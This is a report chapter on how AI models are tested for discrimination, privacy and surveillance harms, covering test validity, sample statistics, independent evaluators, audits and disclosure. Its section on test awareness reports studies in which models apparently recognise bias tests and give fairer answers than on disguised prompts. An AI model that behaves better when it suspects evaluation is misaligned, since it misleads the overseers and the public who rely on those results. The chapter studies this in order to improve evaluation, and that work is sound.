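Testing before a public release does little about these uses. An agency may have a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, follows the agency's own instructions and has access to secret databases, so the public chatbot's test scores would not apply to it. Outside researchers cannot examine a classified system, and the people under surveillance may never learn of it.

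The government's own testers have access, but they work for the same government that uses the models. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency, which mainly intercepts communications, decides which models the review covers. This arrangement makes sense for judging hacking ability, but the agency would have an obvious conflict of interest in judging whether a model makes surveillance too easy. None of the American testing programmes has publicly named government surveillance as a risk, although the contents of the August framework remain secret.

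Someone independent of the agency would have to do that testing. A court, an inspector general or a legislative committee with security clearance could examine a sample of the agency's requests and the model's answers, and commission an uplift study on the version the agency uses. Developers could publish the limits they set for government customers and report whether the models they supply stay within them. These limits restrain only the companies that adopt them, and an agency can still turn to a more willing supplier or download an open model and train it to stop refusing.

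## Judging what a score shows

If a developer reports that its new model gave no discriminatory answers in 3,000 tests, a reader should first ask whether the tests measured discrimination, because running more tests doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. It also matters whether 3,000 tests are enough, what a fair comparison would be, whether the model detected that it was being tested, and what the developer would have done about a bad result.

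### Whether the test measures the harm

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test of discrimination in hiring has low construct validity if it consists only of asking the model whether discrimination is wrong.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed several hundred language-model benchmarks. Its eight recommendations to benchmark makers include defining what they want to measure, measuring only that, choosing questions that represent the task, comparing models statistically and studying the errors. Another is to prepare for contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. The developer with 3,000 clean results would need to explain whether "discriminatory" means treating identical applicants differently or selecting unequal shares of real ones. If the tests were BBQ questions, the result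 would concern stereotypes, not decisions.

Newer tests, in which models act as agents, have similar problems. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) describes audits that found contamination, missing statistical tests and unreliable checking software in widely used agent benchmarks. For example, a checker that searched an assistant's emails for "HIV" would pass a message that named the patient's antiretroviral drugs.

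The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, tested whether models steer home buyers towards different areas by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that automated scoring missed invented information and faulty prompt templates, which staff found by checking the raw data. A score of zero can therefore mean that the software missed the failures. Readers should check whether people read a sample of the replies, including some that the software had passed.

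Many bias tests measure associations, such as whether a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a less stereotypical one. These tests help predict discrimination only if models with weaker associations also make fairer decisions, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports the finding in its title and cites a 2021 study that compared bias scores with behaviour in applications across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held reliably across settings.

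*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the early studies mostly used static word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word by a fixed set of numbers. Some research on later language models also found weak links, but other research found stronger ones, for example when models wrote summaries. A developer that wants to know whether a model discriminates in hiring should therefore test it on hiring tasks.

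The scoring rule can also mislead if it leaves out refusals. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues gave seven models several kinds of task about the same social groups. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice, so 0.5 means no overall preference. When GPT-5.4-mini was asked to choose which group should get authority or resources, it refused 22.9% of the prompts and scored 1.00 on those it answered. On sentence completion it refused only 1.6% and scored 0.574. Under this rule, a model that refused 99 of 100 prompts and gave one stereotypical answer would also score 1.00.

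The researchers, who work for the company Enkrypt AI, conclude that models avoid stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on subtler ones. GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse on these two tasks. The data better support the narrower conclusion that a model's bias score on one kind of task poorly predicts its score on another.

### Sample size and small groups

If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. With 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result is therefore about

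3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 trials the limit is 0.1%. A model that failed at that rate would have about one chance in 20 of passing the test without a failure, and at 100 million conversations a day it would fail 100,000 times a day.

The true rate may be far lower, and the limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. If one conversation in 1,000 asks the model to judge a job applicant, the limit is 100 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Testing before release can rarely rule out failures that rare, so developers also have to look for them after release.

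Repeating test questions adds less evidence than the number of replies suggests. A developer that asks 100 questions 30 times each gets 3,000 replies but covers only 100 situations. Even if every reply is good, the model could still handle up to 3% of situations badly. NIST AI 800-3, a report from the American standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. It favours generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for differences between questions, and demonstrates the method on 22 frontier AI models. The three benchmarks it uses do not test for discriminatory decisions or privacy leaks, but the same statistics apply to tests that do.

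An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 60 of the developer's 3,000 tests concerned wheelchair users. Even if the model passed all 60, its failure rate for them could still be as high as 5%, fifty times the limit for the whole set. If wheelchair users were 2% of a product's users and the model failed only them, a 5% failure rate for them would be 0.1% overall. The developer would need 60,000 tests to establish a limit of 0.1% for each of 20 groups.

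### Compared with what

Suppose a chatbot gets 8% of questions about disability benefits wrong. The previous model got 12% wrong, human advisers get 3% wrong, and people who look for the answer themselves get 25% wrong. The developer has a good reason to replace the old model. A town council does not have a good reason to replace its advisers with the chatbot, unless doing so would let it help many more people. For a charity in a town with no advisers, the relevant comparison is with people who look for the answer themselves, and the chatbot makes far fewer errors than they do.

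Human baselines are hard to get because people must judge the same cases as the model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The requests came from hand-written templates, and names signalled the applicants' race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, or divided $10,000 among the applicants.

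Applicants who had caused their own need through an ordinary choice, such as leaving a job, received on average $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Within the stigmatised group, those who had taken steps to change received $795 more than those who had not. Surveys show that people judge need in much the same way, but Lukk had no human baseline for these appeals.

The models would not be fair just because they agreed with people. Lukk is concerned about models penalising people for stigmatised needs. American disability law can protect people with alcoholism, so a public agency could hardly defend a model's prejudice against them by showing that its staff shared it. A human baseline shows whether a model would make things worse, but not whether the result is acceptable.

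Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If each of five releases is 0.4 percentage points worse than the last, every change may be too small to detect, yet the fifth release is two points worse than the original. Testing each release against the same old model would reveal the decline, as long as the model that grades the replies also stays the same. The National Fair Housing Alliance calls keeping the same grader a significant practical problem, because a supplier may withdraw it.

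### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Lukk cites 2025 research that found this awareness in current models, and other research that found it increased with model size. In Vohra and Ravikiran's discrimination tests, the models usually recognised the simplest design as a test.

A model may recognise a test without changing its answers. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied how answers changed when prompts made either the testing context or the focus on gender more obvious. Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias produced a different distribution of gendered answers. Models also tended to show more bias when they had to choose between fixed options than when the researchers examined the probabilities the models assigned to words.

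FairFund-Bench has the clearest comparison of obvious and disguised tests. In the obvious version, the appeals were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, applicants also had different problems, which Lukk balanced between the groups.

| | Obvious test | Disguised test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split between racial groups (median model) | 100% of prompts | 2% of prompts |
| Average racial gap | $36 | $121 |
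| Average gender gap | $25 | $102 |

If four applicants share $10,000, an equal share is $2,500, so the larger racial gap is about 5% of a share. That gap is small, but the obvious test would not have detected most of it.

Lukk suggests that models may detect the audit and give the socially desirable answer. They may also have learned to respond in a certain way to prompts that resemble bias tests, without inferring the purpose. Or dividing money equally between people with identical needs may be the right answer. Lukk responds to the last explanation by arguing that equal treatment should not depend on how obvious the comparison is. But in the disguised test the applicants had different needs, which gave the models a reason to vary the amounts.

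Chance may also explain part of the increase. Lukk averages the size of the gaps regardless of their direction. If chance put one group $100 ahead in half the models and $100 behind in the other half, the average would be $100, even though no group did better overall. Chance can produce such gaps only when models vary the amounts instead of splitting the money equally. A perfect score on the obvious test therefore gives little assurance about more varied cases, but the higher figures on the disguised test do not prove that the models were hiding a bias.

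FairFund-Bench also showed the reversal between ratings and rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran looked for but did not find. The effect was small. When models ranked requests together, they put Asian applicants 0.067 places behind White applicants.

A developer can make its tests harder to recognise by adding the kind of detail that real users supply. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they did this, though the added details could have affected the decisions for other reasons. The developer should also report how often the model identified the prompts as tests. These studies all concern discrimination. An assistant might recognise just as easily that an invented inbox full of secrets is a privacy test, but researchers would need to check whether this changed how much it disclosed.

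### What should follow from a bad score

Developers have set out more fully what should follow from a bad result on weapons than from one on rights. In their 2025 frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between them set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. None set a threshold for discrimination or privacy loss, though later versions may differ. The closest was Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and so bears on freedom of thought.

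Many of these thresholds describe in words what a model would have to be able to do. A threshold for a rights harm could also be set in words, but numbers are tempting because tests for discrimination readily produce them.

A single limit for every use would be hard to justify, because the acceptable gap depends on the use and reducing one measure of unfairness can increase another. The result also depends on the test. If a developer set a limit of $50 for the racial gap in FairFund-Bench, the models' average gap would be within the limit on the obvious prompts but above it on the disguised ones.

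The measures of severity in the UN Guiding Principles could help developers set different limits for different harms.

| Harm found in a test | Why it may be severe | A limit that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a violent man his former partner's new address | Grave and perhaps impossible to repair | No release after a confirmed case until the developer has fixed the cause |
| The model ranks older job applicants lower | May affect many people, most of whom will never find out | A maximum gap, with a stricter one where nobody reviews the decisions |
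| The model refuses lawful political requests | May affect many people, although they can often use another tool | A maximum refusal rate for each viewpoint and country |

These limits are examples, and a developer would need to discuss them with people at risk of the harm. The developer should not combine the measures into one score, because a harm can be severe on any one of them. If it rated scale and scope from 1 to 5 and multiplied them, revealing one woman's address to a violent man would score 5 (5 × 1), while a mild nuisance to millions would score 10 (2 × 5).

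The developer should also set the limit before seeing the results, and account for sample size. If the limit is a failure rate of 0.1%, zero failures in 1,000 trials doesn't show that the model meets it, because the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Some test questions should stay secret, as in AILuminate.

### NIST's draft guidance and the request for civil rights tests

On 30 January 2026 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. The guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. According to its introduction, as quoted in a comment from Princeton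 University, the draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of the practices also apply to other behaviour.

Eighteen groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sent NIST a comment on 31 March. They argued that the decisions with the most at stake come at the beginning, when testers choose what to measure, and that even a well-run evaluation can miss serious harms if nobody considers civil rights at that point. They asked NIST to:

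- make disparate treatment and disparate impact explicit objectives of evaluations in areas such as housing, lending and employment
- have testers record whether their benchmarks can detect discrimination in the relevant sector
- support new public benchmarks, including tests for steering and for patterns like redlining, the historical denial of loans to particular neighbourhoods
- call for separate results for each protected group, and for human review and field tests alongside automated scoring
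- recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose.

Recording whether a benchmark can detect discrimination is the most useful of these requests, because it would take little work and would stop testers from presenting a general stereotype score as evidence about discrimination in mortgage lending. The request for advice on what to do about harm addresses an important gap, but the groups did not propose how large a difference should lead to action. They also used words such as "require" and "mandatory", which fit poorly in voluntary guidance. Field tests and monitoring after release are outside the draft's scope, because it covers only automated benchmarks.

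The request on disparate impact is especially difficult because the administration opposes that doctrine and has issued an instruction, listed in slides from March (NIST, 2026), to remove references to diversity. Neither the opposition nor the instruction prevents NIST from recommending paired tests.

NIST appears not to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, so no final text could have adopted the groups' requests. In July, guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, still linked to the first draft and left interpreting results out of its scope. On 24 November, NIST invited comments until 22 February on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Uplift studies would also be a good way to test whether a model helps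 stalkers, so rights groups have a reason to comment on that draft too.

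## Who runs the tests and what is published

Developers publish much less about rights harms than outside researchers do. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, privacy, environmental cost, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

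The researchers scored how much detail each report gave on each subject, from 0 to 3. A report with no evaluation got 0. A vague mention, such as "We check for X", got 1, a concrete result with little information about the method got 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it got 3. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so these studies rarely scored zero, while developers scored zero on any subject they left out. However, 0.77 may overstate developers' performance. The study's quarterly averages work out to about 0.56 for reports released with a model, so the higher figure probably includes reports that developers published later.

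The table gives the scores of some well-known developers for bias and privacy, averaged over their models up to October 2025.

| Developer | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Google was the only one of the 16 developers in the published comparison to average 2 for bias, and none did so for privacy.

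Reporting on bias also declined. The quarterly figures average about 0.94 for models released in 2022, 0.87 in 2023, 0.58 in 2024 and 0.42 in the first half of 2025. The researchers found the same trend within companies, so a change in which developers released models is unlikely to be the only cause. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly.

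In the third quarter of 2025, the average score for bias rose to 1.09 and the average for privacy rose from zero to 0.64. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so one report scoring full marks instead of zero would raise the average by 0.27. The researchers stopped collecting reports in October 2025, and later system cards vary in what they report. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes stereotype scores, while OpenAI reports no memorisation tests in the safety and robustness sections of its GPT-6 Astra card.

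The study measured how much developers reported, not the quality of their tests. A developer could get full marks for its reporting on bias by thoroughly describing a BBQ test, which covers only stereotypes.

### Why developers report so little

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that bias is "very contextual" and that there are "no evals" for it. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay".

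The lack of methods is only a partial excuse, since researchers have built hiring and privacy tests that cost about $100 or less per model.

Commercial value explains more of the pattern. Sensitive content was the most consistently reported subject, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. A customer can post a screenshot of a chatbot's insult, but individual job applicants don't see that a model ranks older applicants lower.

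Politics cannot explain the whole decline in bias reporting. The average had already fallen to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before President Trump returned to office, and it rose a year later under his administration. The interview sample is small and includes few people from outside Europe and North America, so it is more useful for identifying possible reasons than for estimating how common each one is.

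### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues used these filings to study which harms companies acknowledge in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They sorted AI incidents from three public databases into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether a company that provided or used the system had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

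In half the cases, no company involved had disclosed the type of risk at either point. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns or attacks on a system), but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

Rights harms fall between these extremes. Fraud, scams and manipulation went undisclosed in 42% of incidents. The share was between 55% and 64% for both discrimination and privacy. Disinformation and surveillance, which the study groups as one type, went undisclosed in 62 of 64 incidents.

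Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that disclosure depends on whether someone can hold the company accountable. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, sue or stop using the product, but a harm spread across society rarely gives anyone a claim. Disclosure of some harms to individuals has improved. In a group of five risk types that includes discrimination and privacy, the undisclosed share fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. But companies seem to have rarely learned from their own incidents. In 82 discrimination incidents, no company had disclosed the risk beforehand, and disclosure followed in only one.

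This is indirect evidence about safety testing, because whether a company warns investors about bias doesn't show whether it tests for it. The study also used a generous standard for disclosure. In August 2018 Microsoft told investors that "Datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information". The researchers counted this as covering an incident that November, in which a separate study found that Microsoft's software read Black basketball players' faces as showing more negative emotions than White players' faces. Microsoft did not say in the warning whether it had tested the software.

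The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the commission, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of its incidents, such as Tesla's driver-assistance crashes, do not involve general-purpose models. Even so, the results fit what the interviewees said about commercial incentives.

There is some evidence that publication changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. They also cite a study in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after independent researchers published those gaps.

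### Who could do the testing

No tester has full access, complete independence and a thorough knowledge of rights.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Knowledge of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, including training data and usage records | Low, because it sells the model | Depends on its staff |
| Hired assessor | Whatever the contract allows | Limited if the developer pays or controls future access | Depends on whom the developer hires |
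| Government institute | Often before release, sometimes with safeguards removed | Independent of the developer, but not of ministers | Probably limited in a security institute, greater in an equality or privacy regulator |
| Academics | Usually the same as any customer | High, apart from funding and hopes of a job | Often strong on bias and privacy |
| Affected communities | Usually only the public product | High, though they have a stake in the result | Strong on how the harm happens, but they may need technical help |

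*Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) sorts assessments by their breadth and the assessor's independence, and points out that each approach involves a trade-off between access and credibility. The best choice therefore depends on the test. Memorisation tests need the training data, so the developer has to run them or give an outsider access. A paired hiring test needs only a customer account, so an outsider can run it and there is little reason to accept the developer's word for the result.

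The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can test frontier models rigorously and securely, and that outsiders are particularly helpful in specialised or classified fields. This describes weapons testing well, but many university researchers already publish tests for discrimination. These researchers choose what to study, however, and Reuel and colleagues found that they concentrate on popular models, mostly American and Chinese. A less famous model used by a government elsewhere might get no outside scrutiny.

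People at risk of harm can correct other mistakes in the tests. Reuel and colleagues warn that tests designed without these people may reflect researchers' assumptions. For example, a bias test with only two genders leaves out non-binary people. A disability group might know that job applicants often explain employment gaps by mentioning medical treatment, and ask for a test of how a model assesses those gaps. Such groups need payment and technical support, or only the best-funded ones can take part.

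The Center for Democracy and Technology published two papers on outside assessment in September 2026. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise, but that reliable tests remain hard to build and there is little agreement on the main risks. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring audits, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

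The FRONTIER Act, a current proposal, would create licensed verification organisations to check AI companies' work, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Licensing would determine who may assess a model, but whoever wrote the licence conditions would still have to decide whether assessors must look for discrimination.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In autumn 2026, Anthropic began a new kind of outside assessment in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture staff will test its models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own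 independent evaluator*, adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR, the non-profit evaluator. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, the evaluators disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

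METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and say whether the missing evidence mattered to the findings, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust. METR also publicly disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

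This disagreement is some evidence against the fear that evaluators who depend on a company for access will always flatter it, but it is only one case, and the fear is reasonable. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises an independence standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors. He argues that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that its donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot stop hopes of future access from influencing an evaluation.

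Better disclosure rules could fix the problems with jobs and donors. The problem of future access needs a different solution, such as a contract that guarantees an evaluator access to the next several models whatever it finds. Tech Policy Press describes many assessors as small organisations that could also easily come to rely financially on the companies they assess.

A week after the METR announcement, the law professor Evelyn Aswad raised "some inconvenient questions" about outside evaluation in Just Security's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's announcements leave open one such question, whether anyone will test for rights harms. METR's first reports concern AI that speeds up AI research, and another partner, SecureBio, specialises in biological risks. Accenture's work on safeguards might cover surveillance or harassment, but Anthropic did not mention discrimination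 or privacy among the company's tasks.

Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Three of the researchers who did the study of developers' reports work there, so Hugging Face has staff who know how to test for bias. Any agreement would still have to cover bias testing.

### A plan for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to check the safety claims and practices of leading developers, much as accountants check financial statements. It proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI generally. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements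 and assess the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Several of the proposed safeguards address the problems Bak-Coleman identifies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. Standard contracts would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. The researchers also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits, but this does not make the safeguards less sensible.

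In their summary, Brundage and colleagues divide the risks into misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Discrimination is not among their examples, though it could fit under unintended behaviour, which includes harm to users or others from a model's unreliable performance. Information security includes the theft of user data, but an assistant can also violate privacy without a security breach, for example by telling a landlord about a tenant's illness.

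Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. If a developer makes no claims about discrimination and has no policy on it, an auditor would have to rely on regulations and best practices. Regulations on discrimination mostly apply to employers, lenders and other users of models. But Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to set their own measures, so a contract could require a hiring test or a privacy test whether or not the developer had promised one.

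### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test for rights harms often have to do what a company's terms forbid. For example, they send the requests a stalker would send to check whether a model will help, or try to extract personal data to check whether the model has memorised it. A developer's software cannot easily distinguish these researchers from real abusers, and the developer may close their accounts or threaten to sue.

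American law gives researchers some protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create accounts for fake job seekers to test recruitment websites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington ruled that breaking the websites' terms to do this would not be a crime under the main computer-misuse law. The ruling did not stop websites from closing the accounts. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on bias in generative AI from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

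A safe harbour would fill part of this gap. It is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish people who do research in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours for safety researchers and auditors who follow established best practices, and want them designed so that nobody escapes responsibility for real harm. For rights tests, suitable conditions might be that researchers use invented people or volunteers, stop if they find a real person's private data, and tell the developer promptly. The promise should protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since they cannot run the test without an account.

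Abusers may pose as researchers, an excuse that already appears in AILuminate's test prompts. Developers can reduce this risk by registering researchers before they start and ignoring any claim to be a researcher made in the chat. An independent body should be able to review rejected applications, because a company could otherwise admit only researchers who are friendly to it.

Researchers also need a way to report what they find. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Avijit Ghosh presented a scheme modelled on how security researchers report software flaws, with a process for settling disputes. Disputes over rights harms are likely because a developer may agree that a gap exists but deny that it is a flaw.

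Reuel and colleagues propose a different safe harbour, for people who report results in good faith. If it covered developers, it would reduce the legal risk of publishing unfavourable bias test results, but a broad version could deprive victims of evidence. A narrower version would bar courts from treating the decision to run a test as proof of wrongdoing, but still let them consider the results and what the developer did about them.

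### When secrecy is justified

Developers and governments give several reasons for withholding tests, and most of these reasons are stronger for weapons than for bias. A detailed report on how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help someone else make one. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold some details of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats for this reason. A report that a model favours one group of job applicants by three percentage points gives an attacker nothing to use.

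The reason Anthropic gave for its redactions is also weak when applied to the results of bias tests. Information about computing power or training methods may help a competitor build a stronger model, but the difference between two interview rates will not. The competitor's sales staff might use that difference to compare the models, and customers would benefit from the comparison.

The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) examines the security risks of giving outsiders access to frontier models. These risks are serious when evaluators need a model's weights or a version without safeguards, but they hardly arise in a test that any customer could run.

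Keeping some questions secret, as AILuminate does, is sensible in both fields, but it doesn't justify hiding the whole test. A tester can still publish the method, a sample of the questions and all the scores. Anthropic came close to this when it released its political prompts and grading instructions.

Some results of rights tests need protection. A tester who extracts someone's medical history should publish how many attempts succeeded, but not the text. A prompt that reliably reveals home addresses, or a method that helps agents find people in hiding, should stay private until the developer has fixed the problem. Meanwhile, the tester can usually report what kind of harm occurred and how often.

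Withholding results for fear of lawsuits is different, because the secrecy protects the company against the people it may have harmed. A developer may understandably want to withhold a bad result from a hiring test, but the applicants and employers who rely on the model have a stronger interest in seeing it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on assessors' private judgement. She is writing about loss of control, where there are no settled methods and some of the evidence is sensitive. Her argument is easier to act on in testing for discrimination, because a tester can publish the invented résumés, the instructions, the model's answers and the calculation, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test.
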